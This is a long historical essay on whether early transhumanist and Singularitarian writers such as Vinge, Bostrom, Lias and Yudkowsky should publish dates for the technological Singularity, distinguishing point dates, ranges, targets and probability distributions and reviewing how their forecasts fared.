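# Announcing a Date for the Singularity: Early Transhumanist Norms and the Case Against Date-Setting

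## The early Singularity writers and the kinds of date they gave

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical event in which people create an intelligence greater than human, after which the world changes too fast or too deeply for anyone to foresee the result. Since the 1990s, people who expect this event have argued over whether to tell the public when it will come. Some have published years or ranges of years, while others have declined because they think nobody has grounds for a date and a wrong one discredits the subject. Publicly naming a definite time for a predicted event is called date-setting, a term also used for predicting the end of the world. The argument began among transhumanists, who want to use technology to move past the limits of the human body and mind, and it now also covers the timetables that AI companies publish.

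### Vinge's event and Vinge's range

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea of the Singularity its usual form. His page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed piece on it to the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. He presented the full argument ten years later at a symposium on future technology co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. NASA listed him among the featured speakers in the proceedings.

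In that talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. He called the event a singularity because people would then have to discard their existing models of the world as "a new reality rules". The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in conversation to describe accelerating technical progress in general, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who had reasoned in the 1960s that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Vinge thought this runaway process might transform the world in a month or two,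 or even in a day or two.

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; links between people and computers might grow so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on that trend. He believed the event would come within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

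The two statements differ slightly. Thirty years from 1993 is 2023, but the range ends in 2030, seven years after the date by which Vinge expected the event. He also didn't say what probability he meant by "surprised", so a reader cannot tell whether he allowed one chance in four of being wrong or one in fifty.

Vinge also made his forecast conditional, allowing that the Singularity might never happen. In that case, he wrote, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of ever more complex chips, and nothing would ever "wake up". He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. That meant 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's own range. But a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, in which case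 the machines of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Five years after the essay, when Vinge ranked the possible outcomes from most to least probable, he put "no Singularity" second because people might never learn to manage very complex software.

### The lists and the Institute

Most of the early argument took place by email. Perry Metzger started the Extropians list, as Max More (2001), president of the Extropy Institute, confirmed in a message pointing to the 1991 entry in the Institute's history. The Extropians were optimists about technology and mostly libertarian. According to the LessWrong post *a double feature on the extropians*, prominent members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a very young writer on AI. The group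 was used to putting dates on distant technologies. The post describes how, in 1995, Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others gave their best estimates of when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids.

The Extropians list also hosted the nearest thing to a formal examination of Vinge's idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to test any one claim, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone, including Good, Minsky, Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Thirteen people wrote comments, Vinge replied, and the discussion then opened to everyone on the list for two weeks in September 1998. By the end Hanson had given up on his plan. He concluded that Vinge meant little more by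 the word than that big changes will come when superhumans do, and that Vinge's opinions about how soon were not part of the concept, so a person could accept the Singularity and reject his dates of 2005 to 2030, or the reverse.

When Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new list for Singularitarians, he named the Extropians list as its parent and reported a repeated complaint that people there said too little about what to do now. In 2000, he used "Singularitarian" to mean someone who wants the Singularity and works to bring it about. The SL4 list followed, with a first message on 6 February 2000 according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The letters stand for "Shock Level Four", the top level on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about the future is. The list catered to people who had already absorbed the ideas at the lower levels. In an invitation to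 an online chat, Yudkowsky said that people on SL4 usually preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again.

On 27 July of the same year, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit. According to Timelines, its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "friendly" meant safe and well disposed to people. From 2006 to 2012 the Institute ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. The founding matters to the question of dates because some of the people discussing when the Singularity would come were now also trying to build it and asking for donations to do so.

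### Five ways of speaking about time

The bluntest kind of prediction is a point date, a single year with no range or probability. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the two best-known examples: 2029 for a machine with human-level intelligence and 2045 for the Singularity. *In the Year 9595*, by the sceptic Michael Shermer in Scientific American, describes the Singularity Summit of October 2011, where hundreds of people gathered in New York to hear about the world's progress towards 2045. Kurzweil explained his reasons for these years at book length, but people repeated the years without them.

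Vinge gave a range, 2005 to 2030, and favoured no year within it. The range could be wrong at either end, since a superhuman machine in 2004 would have counted against him as much as the lack of one in 2031. People who reduce the range to its first year, last year or midpoint misstate his prediction.

A target date is the date by which a group intends to achieve something, which may differ from when it expects to succeed. In 1998, Yudkowsky had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", and he explained that the year was a target, not a prediction. When asked for a guess, he gave the same range as Vinge.

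A forecaster can also give a probability distribution over dates, which states how likely the event is in each year or period and how likely it is never to happen. Good gave one point on such a distribution in the 1960s, when he judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His median date, the date by which he thought the event as likely as not to have happened, therefore fell before 2001.

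*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) set out "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, and many readers took this for a prediction. In a postscript of March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. His median, if he had one, was therefore later than 2033, and he spread the rest of his probability broadly over the century and beyond. The postscript is compatible with the paper, because one can make the case for a claim without thinking it likely.

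Finally, a writer can refuse to give a date. In October 2000 Andrew Lias (2000), a member of the Extropians list, agreed that an explosion of intelligence was becoming a real possibility but would not say when. It might happen by 2020, he wrote, or in 2520, or tomorrow if some obscure line of research produced a breakthrough. "We simply don't know what factors may advance or retard the date." Yet in the same message he saw a reasonable possibility that the Singularity would come in his own lifetime, which still amounts to a loose probability with a loose deadline.

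### What the dates are dates of

Two people who name different years may be talking about different events. Even a single writer could date several separate events, as Bostrom's paper shows. He began with the hardware needed to match the brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, which carry signals about 100 times a second at perhaps 5 bits a signal. That gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec had compared the retina with programs that detect edges in images and estimated 10¹⁴, a thousand times lower. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Computing speed would have to double about six times to reach the low estimate and about sixteen times to reach the high one, and Bostrom assumed that each doubling would take 12 to 18 months. He treated software as a separate problem, for which he looked to neuroscience,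 and superintelligence as a further step.

| Event | Bostrom's date |
|---|---|
| The fastest supercomputer reaches the low estimate of the brain's power | 2004 to 2008 |
| The fastest supercomputer reaches the high estimate | 2015 to 2024 |
| Leading AI laboratories have machines of sufficient power | Within ten years after the first such supercomputer |
| Neuroscientists know enough to copy the brain's basic methods | About 2012 ("a wild guess") |
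| Superintelligence | Less than 50% likely by 2033 (added in 2008) |

The first of these dates came true. Bostrom noted in another postscript that by October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which passed the low estimate. He added that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough in recent years. "2004 to 2008" was therefore a successful forecast of hardware, but anyone who had read it as a forecast of thinking machines would have counted it a failure. A later compilation of Singularity predictions did confuse the two, listing Bostrom under 2004, which in his paper is only the earliest date for the hardware.

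The word "superhuman" is also ambiguous. Vinge separated weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might think for a thousand years without reaching one human insight. Mind uploading means mapping a particular person's brain in fine detail and running the result on a computer. Bostrom thought that an upload would at first work exactly as the original brain did, and that on a fast computer it would count as weakly superintelligent. A date for the first upload is therefore a date for the Singularity on the weak reading, but only for a possible step towards it on the strong one. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Vinge's standard for superhuman intelligence was lower and less distinct.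 He included people with sufficiently close links to computers, and remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

Kurzweil and Vinge disagreed less about when machines would catch up with people than about what would follow. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, falls within Vinge's range, a year before it ends. His date for the Singularity, 2045, is fifteen years after the range ends, but it marks a much larger change than the first machine to outthink a person. Scientific American described it as the year in which machine intelligence would exceed that of all humanity a billion times over and people would achieve immortality. Kurzweil left sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, while Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after the first superhuman mind appeared.

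## The early case for refusing to name a date

Lias made the fullest early argument for keeping quiet about dates in two messages to the Extropians list on 4 and 5 October 2000. He was answering a member who thought the technological predictions of the previous twenty years had been too optimistic. The member expected progress to continue, though never as fast as people wanted, and cited the space colonies and moving pavements that people had once expected by 2000.

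Lias agreed that such predictions almost always turn out wrong, but he thought it just as dangerous to assume that they are wrong only because they are too optimistic. Science fiction writers of the genre's "golden age" had imagined colonies or even cities on the Moon by 2000, but none had imagined a computer that wasn't gigantic. Readers therefore could not correct the enthusiasts' dates simply by adding a few decades. Lias's own examples of possible dates ran from the next day to 2520, and he called it "rather foolish" to assert that the Singularity would come before any given time.

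### Unknown factors

Lias first argued that nobody can assert a deadline because the date depends on factors nobody can yet assess. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, replied that this was "too harsh". He wrote that people could assign probabilities if they assumed that no major war, asteroid or sudden change of climate struck civilisation first. On that assumption, he thought the Singularity was extremely unlikely to happen the next day, but that its probability would then rise quickly to a peak slightly after 2020. He would be "genuinely surprised" if it had not happened by 2050.

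The next day Lias conceded almost all of this. He explained that he had picked 2520 and "tomorrow" as deliberate extremes, and that he would share Leitl's surprise if 2050 passed without a Singularity. He still allowed for one possibility he took from Vinge, though both men doubted it. The brain might be five or six orders of magnitude more complex than people estimated, in which case copying its intelligence might be feasible in principle but impossible in practice.

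If computing power kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, as Bostrom had assumed in 1998, an underestimate of that size would delay sufficient hardware by only about 17 to 30 years. The delay would be far longer if the doubling stopped before then, or if nobody could write software for so complex a system. A forecaster can allow for both by spreading the probability over a wider range of dates and assigning some of it to "never". The argument from unknown factors therefore rules out stating a deadline as a certainty, but it does not rule out an answer like Leitl's.

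A forecast can also handle an unknown factor by making the date conditional on it. *Singularity, part 4*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, answers the question of when with "It depends" and then gives dates. It says a large, well-funded effort that tried many routes at once might produce early laboratory prototypes of nanomachines within a decade. The essay expects no such effort, so it gives 2030 or even 2040 as a better estimate.

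Two years earlier, Leitl had been more doubtful about forecasting. In a message that Hanson quoted in July 1998, Leitl advised people to keep adjusting their models as they fell into the Singularity and not to "forecast too far too soon". Hanson asked him what would count as a sensible speculation. According to another reply to Hanson in the same exchange, it was dangerous to assume that anyone could make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because that assumption gave people the illusion that they could plan sensibly. These warnings are compatible with what Leitl wrote in 2000. They concern the world during and after the change, and a person can estimate when the change will begin without knowing how it will go.

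One argument about the limits of prediction counts against any date for the Singularity. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* discusses a definition of the Singularity as a prediction horizon, the point beyond which people cannot foresee events. That horizon moves further out as people advance, even though accelerating progress lets them see fewer years ahead, so it has no fixed date, although many people give it one, sometimes around 2035. On this reading, even a probability distribution would be a mistake, because there is no single event for it to describe. The argument doesn't apply to a date for the first machine more intelligent than a person, since that is an event whatever people can foresee beyond it.

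### Failed promises

Lias's second argument was that AI researchers had "repeatedly embarrassed" their field with over-confident estimates, and he saw no reason to trust the next one. He gave no examples, but some were well known. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Digital Trends' *top 10 bad tech predictions* dates the remark to 1956, though it is usually traced to a book Simon published in 1965. Either way, the deadline had passed long before 2000. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer could hold a five-minute conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly. Those fifty years ended in 2000, the year Lias wrote his messages, and no machine had met the forecast.

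In Britain, such predictions became part of a case against paying for the research. The mathematician James Lighthill, who reviewed the field for the national research council in 1973, complained that people had publicised predictions that went beyond what most AI researchers expected, and that those researchers were embarrassed when the predictions failed. Public funding for AI research in Britain shrank after his report. Lighthill also had technical objections, mainly that the methods of the time broke down on problems of realistic size, so the missed predictions don't fully explain the cuts.

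Leitl gave a commercial example from the 1980s, quoting an essay from the community around Lisp, a programming language then popular in AI. Companies were selling expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. According to the essay, some early promoters raised expectations too high, and when the products disappointed, people often blamed the firms that supplied Lisp. This fits Lias's claim that outsiders punish sound work along with oversold work. But the essay came from an injured party, and Leitl himself found it "somewhat miffed-sounding". The promises were also about what the products could do and how easily firms could deliver them, not about when human-level AI would arrive, so the episode is evidence about overselling in general.

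These cases show that some prominent people were badly wrong, but they are much weaker evidence of how often forecasters in general were wrong. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online catalogue, lists 37 dated forecasts made between 1958 and 2026, but includes only those that have failed or are still open. It leaves out forecasts that came true, such as Bostrom's date for brain-scale hardware, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. In a 1973 survey, the same year as Lighthill's report, AI researchers estimated when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, and MIRI judged that they "did pretty well".

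Stuart Armstrong, who studied the poor record of AI predictions with Kaj Sotala, concluded on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that people should not trust predicted timelines and should widen their error bars. He wrote that anyone who names a date with great confidence is probably completely wrong, and that the reader's own gut feeling is no better than an expert's. The research group AI Impacts is slightly less negative in *Accuracy of AI Predictions*. It finds that individual predictions disagree so much that many must be wrong by decades, but still considers such predictions "potentially fairly informative". Both conclusions count against a confident point date, but a forecaster who gives a range of several decades already follows most of Armstrong's advice.

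The embarrassments also affected who was willing to speak. According to a later, informal account from people familiar with the Singularity Institute's study of such predictions, many researchers who had lived through the AI bubble of the 1980s moved their own expected dates later. Many also had a strong taboo against making predictions, because they feared that raised expectations would harm the field again. The account includes no names or numbers, so it is weak evidence of how common the taboo was. If it is right, though, it complicates Lias's second argument. When the people who remember the last failure stop giving dates in public, the published predictions come mostly from less cautious people and make the field look more overconfident than it is.

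### Credibility

By his second message Lias had accepted that people could estimate the date, and he rested his refusal on what he called his "major concern", credibility. His reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. The people who have thought hardest about the Singularity have warnings that others may one day urgently need to hear.
2. If they tie those warnings to a date, the date may pass without the event, as it does for evangelicals who predict the Rapture.
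3. Outsiders will then distrust their later predictions and all their other ideas as well.
4. The group is already "far enough on the fringe" and has little reputation to lose.
5. It should therefore name no date in public.

The Singularity frightened Lias, and he did not think it was remote. He wrote that he would probably lobby to delay it if he saw a workable way to do so. He wanted people to avoid naming a date so that others would still listen to their warnings.

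This argument is broader than the other two because it applies even to careful forecasters. Someone who gives a well-judged median date should expect it to pass without the event about half the time. A full probability distribution is safer in principle, since no single year can refute it, but only if the audience remembers the whole distribution. Readers had already turned Bostrom's "case for believing" into a prediction, and people repeated Kurzweil's years without his reasons. Lias thought that even "Sometime in the 21st Century" might later hurt the group.

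The argument also concerns only what people say in public. Lias admitted to "private guesstimates" but declined to stake his reputation on them. He and Leitl largely agreed about when the Singularity would come but disagreed about whether to state a date publicly. That question depends on the third premise, a claim about how audiences react to a missed date, which Lias supported with only two brief examples, AI research and the evangelicals.

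In place of a date, he proposed telling the public that a crucial event in human history was approaching and that, although nobody knew when, it might well happen within their lifetimes. The passing of a particular year cannot refute such a claim, which is also a weakness. *Can AI going FOOM be "surprised" and revised*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks how anyone could revise an estimate of a risk if nothing ever showed that it had ceased to be imminent, and at what point people should turn to other problems. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.) A warning without a date can also lose its audience if people hear it for thirty years and have no way to tell whether it has failed. One remedy that doesn't require naming a year is to say which observations would count against the warning.

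A year after the thread, Leitl joked that a date of 2040 or 2050 had the "additional advantage" that its author could escape ridicule by retreating to a home for the elderly or into the dewar, the flask in which cryonics companies store frozen bodies. He had made the same joke about his own date of 2050 in his reply to Lias. People who worry about their reputations can in fact protect themselves by choosing a late date as well as by choosing none. Yudkowsky answered in October 2001 that anyone who cannot bear the thought of public embarrassment has a very poor basis for planning. Such a person would prepare for 2040, whereas Yudkowsky put nine-tenths of the probability between 2005 and 2020, or between 2005 and 2025 if nobody organised a drive for the Singularity. He called a date of 2050 absurd and added, "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong."

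Yudkowsky's reply works against someone who is only afraid of looking foolish. It is weaker against Lias, who worried about the standing of the whole group and its warnings. Yudkowsky accepted part of this worry, granting that looking foolish might make it harder to gather support for his causes, but he thought planning for the wrong decade would do more harm. But a person can plan for 2005 to 2020 without saying so in public, as Lias's private guesses show, so the danger of bad planning is not by itself a reason to publish a date.

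### A proposal without a rule

Lias wrote that "we should" avoid dates, like someone trying to persuade a group to adopt a policy. Neither he nor Leitl cited an existing rule. Later replies drifted away from the question. A member called Emlyn discussed the decline of software quality, and J. R. Molloy and another member argued about secret military AI and who would colonise Mars.

Singularitarians went on giving dates freely. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, written for readers who already knew transhumanist ideas, Gordon Worley called "When will the Singularity happen?" the question people asked Singularitarians most. He reported that their answers all fell between the present and about 2030. The earliest predictions of a "hard take-off", a very sudden Singularity, were for 2005 to 2010. According to Worley, most Singularitarians agreed that if nothing had happened by 2030, some disaster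 had probably prevented it. In January 2002 a member of the Extropians list found Yudkowsky's earlier range of 2008 to 2025 in the archives and asked whether it had changed. Yudkowsky replied with 2005 to 2020 and said that 2008 to 2015 was more likely, and nobody in the exchange treated the question as improper.

By 2006 Yudkowsky had become scornful of date-setting. On the SL4 list, Bob Seidensticker asked him whether to warn people about irresponsible predictions that the public believed. Yudkowsky thought he could not fix popular futurism, and said that building an AI would be easier than getting people "to stop trying to predict AI's arrival time". He wrote that he had learned about the psychology of judgement only in 2003, and had then thrown out all his earlier futurism and started again.

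Yudkowsky drew on psychology for an argument that Lias had not used. Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable, but people often judge the detailed version to be more likely. In one experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a group of professional forecasters rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group gave a higher probability to the same break combined with a Russian invasion of Poland. Yudkowsky applied this to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which he thought contained "far, far too many details to be true". His examples were about method. For instance, it is more probable that someone will create AI than that someone will create it by reverse-engineering the brain.

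The argument against detailed predictions also applies to dates, since a year is a detail. Suppose a forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of arriving within forty years and spreads that chance evenly. Any single year then has a probability of 2%, and any ten-year range has 20%. The argument therefore counts strongly against a single year, less against a range, and not at all against the distribution as a whole. It also creates only a presumption against the detailed claim. Yudkowsky conceded that one could make the same complaint about a detailed physics textbook, and that a proper criticism of Kurzweil would have to show that a particular detail was wrong. Anyone who rejects 2029 or 2045 on these grounds still has to examine Kurzweil's reasons for choosing those years.

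## The case for publishing target dates and ranges

Yudkowsky scorned date-setting in 2006, but he had earlier set a date himself. In 2000 he published *The Plan to Singularity*, a very long plan that set a target of 2010, "with 2005 being preferable" (Yudkowsky, 2000). It described the technologies, people and money that he thought would produce an intelligence greater than human. He called it an "interventionist timeline", meaning that he was explaining how to change the future rather than predicting it.

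### A target set by a deadline

Yudkowsky wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but repeatedly redesign itself, using each improvement in its intelligence to make the next, until it surpassed people. He based his date for finishing it on a comparison with nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves.

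He began by estimating when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate, nobody stepped in to speed it up, and none of the other technologies arrived first. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995, and adjusted it for later news. He gave nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving by 2012, a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then led him to move the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. He estimated 2020 for AI and 2040 for mind uploading.

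The order worried Yudkowsky because he expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to nuclear war or to war with nanotechnological weapons, which lacked the built-in limitations that had made nuclear war unlikely. He admitted that he found the stages hard to picture, but he thought most people would probably die and humanity might not survive. He believed a superhuman mind could prevent the catastrophe if it existed first, but at current rates it would come ten years too late. He thought a determined effort could make up those ten years, because AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and much harder to speed up, so he ruled it out, which left AI by 2010 as the target. He preferred 2005 because nanotechnology might well arrive before the midpoint of its estimated range, and elsewhere in the Plan he feared that the deadline was already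 nearer 2005.

A target set this way is weak evidence of when AI is likely to arrive, because it depends on the danger rather than the difficulty of the work. If Yudkowsky had learned that nobody could build nanotechnology before 2030, he could have postponed his target by twenty years, even though building an AI would have been just as hard. He made this distinction himself when he wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date" but "the probable deadline" for beating more destructive technologies.

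The target did imply that the date was feasible, since he had rejected uploading for being too far behind, but feasibility depended on money. He guessed that the work could start with about $100,000, and admitted that even an institute with a couple of dozen staff might not finish by 2005 or 2010. In the 2001 version of his essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, he wrote that he would have a reasonable chance of finishing by 2005 "if someone handed me a hundred million dollars a year".

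The method Yudkowsky called "navigation" can justify aiming at a date that one will probably miss. He judged an action by how far it changed the probabilities of good and bad futures. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%, while another leads to them with probabilities of 20% and 45%. If the remaining outcomes count for nothing, the second action is better whenever the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good, because it lowers the chance of war by ten percentage points and the chance of the Singularity by only five. By the same reasoning, if working towards 2010 raised the chance of AI arriving by then from 5% to 15%, the effort could be well worth making even though it would still have an 85% chance of failing.

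These arguments support having a target date, but they do not by themselves justify announcing it. Lias could have accepted them all and kept the year to himself. Yudkowsky's reasons for publishing were mostly practical. He was looking for programmers, donors and someone to found an institute, and he could hardly ask people to organise years of work around a deadline without telling them the date. He wrote the Plan for readers who already knew the subject, and advised a gentler approach to newcomers. Lias was mainly worried about what outsiders would think, so the two men disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. But Yudkowsky put the Plan on the open web, where outsiders could read it.

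### From 2025 to 2008

Yudkowsky also made forecasts, which changed much more than his target did. His first forecast gave a later date than most of those that followed. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, his 1996 essay *Staring Into the Singularity* contains a calculation that points to 2021, based on hardware trends and a simple model of computers improving their own hardware.

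| When Yudkowsky gave it | Date | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2021 | Calculation from hardware trends |
| September 1999 | 2020 | Forecast if he was "not running things" |
| September 1999 | 2005 | When he would "like to have it done" |
| October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | "Hoped-for timeline" |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
| January 2001 | 2008, with a range up to 2020 | Forecast |
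| October 2001 | 2005 to 2020, peaking at 2008 to 2010 | Probability distribution |
| January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Forecast |

The most precise of these dates was the least serious as a prediction. In an email headed "The next 100 months", written nine months before the real Singularity Institute existed, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined that nothing much would happen until July 2007. A future Singularity Institute would then ask to use the world's spare computing power for one day the following January. At 9 a.m. on 8 January 2008 the seed AI would begin to rewrite itself wholesale. An hour later it would take over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement, and by 2 p.m. the Singularity would have happened everywhere, with "no time to panic". He ended by saying that this was how people ought to run things, so the timetable described a preference. By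 the time he published the Plan, he had given up on running the AI across the internet because too much could go wrong.

Fifteen months later, 2008 reappeared, this time as a forecast. Yudkowsky told the Extropians list in January 2001 that he had moved the Singularity "from 2025 to 2008". Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, remembered a still older figure of 2035, doubted that 2008 hardware would be good enough without some major breakthrough, and asked what Yudkowsky was counting on.

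Yudkowsky gave four reasons for the move from 2025 to 2008. The main one was that he had stopped imagining the seed AI as a project for the whole human race and believed he had worked out how to build it himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also lowered his estimate of the computing power needed to match a person by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so he reasoned that the brain needs enormous numbers of them working in parallel to do what a faster machine could do one step at a time. If computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, the rate Bostrom had assumed, this reduction brings the necessary hardware forward by about 10 to 20 years. That is enough to explain the whole move, provided the argument about neurons is sound. Yudkowsky offered no evidence for it beyond the comparison, and when a critic asked for a write-up and peer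 review, he replied that he was not "making a career out of that argument".

His third reason was that nanotechnology and several other fields had advanced faster than he expected. His fourth was that he had started asking a different question. He used to ask how absurd it was to expect a state pension, and now he asked how soon he had to finish anything he wanted done before the Singularity. The first question depends on how late the Singularity might be, and the second on how early. A person can therefore switch from naming a late year to naming an early one without changing any belief about when the event will happen, which may explain part of his shift from 2025 to 2008.

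Chris Hibbert, another member of the list, suggested that the figures might be "conservative guesses" from someone who thought it crucial to win a race, and asked what other people's conservative estimate would be. Samantha Atkins, a software engineer, thought that anyone who projected so large a result within seven years should give people some evidence and an engineering plan. Yudkowsky answered that he had only said he thought he knew how to build the AI. He had not yet produced a full design, raised the money or hired the engineers, and the Institute was still waiting for tax-exempt status. Atkins had the stronger argument. Yudkowsky needed no engineering plan to defend 2008 as a date by which to be ready, but he had also offered it as his best guess, and a best guess should allow for all the work that nobody had started.

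### What the range meant

By October 2001, Yudkowsky preferred to give his forecast as a curve. It peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. The Singularity Institute's guess was almost the same, 2005 to 2020 and probably 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky later explained that he had arrived at such a wide range by taking his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until the Singularity no longer seemed very likely to come before the first year or after the last.

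Yudkowsky's range was more informative than Vinge's because he also said how likely the date was to fall within it. If "below 5%" applies separately to dates before and after the range, about 90% is left for the years within it, which matches the "nine-tenths" he gave the next day.

Yudkowsky also assumed in his forecast that there would be no nuclear war or violent revolt against technology, and that the Singularity Institute existed. He extended the range to 2025 if there was no organised drive for the Singularity. He thus treated his own project as one of the causes of the event he was forecasting. This is reasonable for someone who intends to build the technology, but it made his forecast more like a target. Anyone who doubted that a small nonprofit could change the date by years also had a reason to doubt the forecast.

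Yudkowsky was at times much more certain than the curve suggests. In July 2001, he told people under forty that they had "a cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age, because he could assign no real probability to a Singularity as late as 2030. By then, he thought, new technologies would have either killed everyone or saved them. When another member invited numerical arguments, Yudkowsky asked what good they would do, since there was enough slack in the numbers to prove anything. He relied instead on his "feel for these technologies". This weakens the case for publishing, because readers can examine a forecast only if it comes with a method, as Bostrom's hardware estimates did.

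### Target, forecast and the fear of looking foolish

Readers confused target dates with forecasts even when Yudkowsky was there to correct them. In October 2001 he asked the list to pretend, "as a mental exercise", that everything they did had to be finished by 2008 to do any good. Spike Jones, who expected the Singularity in about fifty years, took this for a school of thought and asked what to call people who make no plans beyond eight or ten years. Yudkowsky protested that knowing how to plan for an eight-year cutoff did not restrict him to planning for one. The next morning Dan Clemmensen summarized the members' forecasts and listed 2008 as Yudkowsky's, and Yudkowsky replied with his curve.

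Clemmensen named a near date in public without arranging his life around it. His date, 2006, was the earliest in the discussion, but he and his wife were still saving to retire in about 2015 and to send a daughter to college in 2008. He explained that his projection might be wrong, and that if it was right, money would mean nothing anyway.

A member then wondered whether young people expected an earlier Singularity because they were used to faster change. Clemmensen answered that he was in his fifties and expected it sooner than Yudkowsky did, which is a good counterexample, though only one. Leitl followed with his joke about the safety of distant dates, which Yudkowsky called "a very important point" before giving his reply about embarrassment and bad planning. Yudkowsky put 2050 "beyond the fringes of probability" unless a catastrophe destroyed the forces driving technology, and he added,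 "I expose myself to the test of fire."

That last remark is probably the best reason in these messages for publishing a forecast. Stating a range and a probability helps others judge whether to trust the forecaster's next prediction. But nothing in the exchange suggests that people who named later dates were afraid. Jones had given his estimate of fifty years openly, and Leitl was laughing at himself as much as at anyone, since he had named 2050 as his own outer limit. Accusing people of fear also doesn't show that their later dates are wrong.

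In January 2002, the member who asked Yudkowsky for his current range believed that Yudkowsky had once predicted a sudden Singularity in 2006. Yudkowsky could not remember doing so but took the man's word for it. The questioner suspected that he himself had been confused by quoted messages, and 2006 was in fact Clemmensen's year. The later compilation that listed Bostrom under 2004 listed Yudkowsky under 2005, which was the start of his range and his preferred target, but not the year he thought most likely. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, counted against him a prediction that his team would be able to develop human-level AI before 2010.

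Careful readers such as Hibbert could separate the target from the forecast, but most people had little chance of doing so. In the 2001 version of *Staring Into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not "project" the Singularity but had a "target date". That same year, however, he gave the list projections that overlapped almost completely with the targets. His forecast peaked at 2008 to 2010, while the Institute hoped to finish in about 2008 and the Plan's target was 2010. When he announced the Plan on 1 January 2000, he wrote only that "the target date is 2010" if work started soon, and left out that he did not consider it the most likely date.

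### After the dates

The years 2005, 2008 and 2010 passed without a superhuman intelligence. So did 2020, the end of a range to which Yudkowsky had given a 90% probability, and 2025, his limit if nobody organised a drive for the Singularity. A well-calibrated forecaster should miss one 90% range in ten, so that miss alone does not prove bad judgement. Stronger evidence against his judgement is that his dates became less accurate between 1996 and 2001, as he thought harder about AI and came closer to working on it. His abandoned dates of 2025 and 2035 were both better than 2008. His claim that everything would be settled before 2030 is still open.

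The deadline behind the target was wrong as well. The self-copying nanomachines he feared had not been built by 2010, or by 2020, the end of his 95% range. A group that followed the Plan would have hurried to build a superhuman AI to escape a danger that did not appear when predicted. This is a serious drawback if haste makes the AI less safe, and a target date can cause such haste even among people who understand that it is not a forecast.

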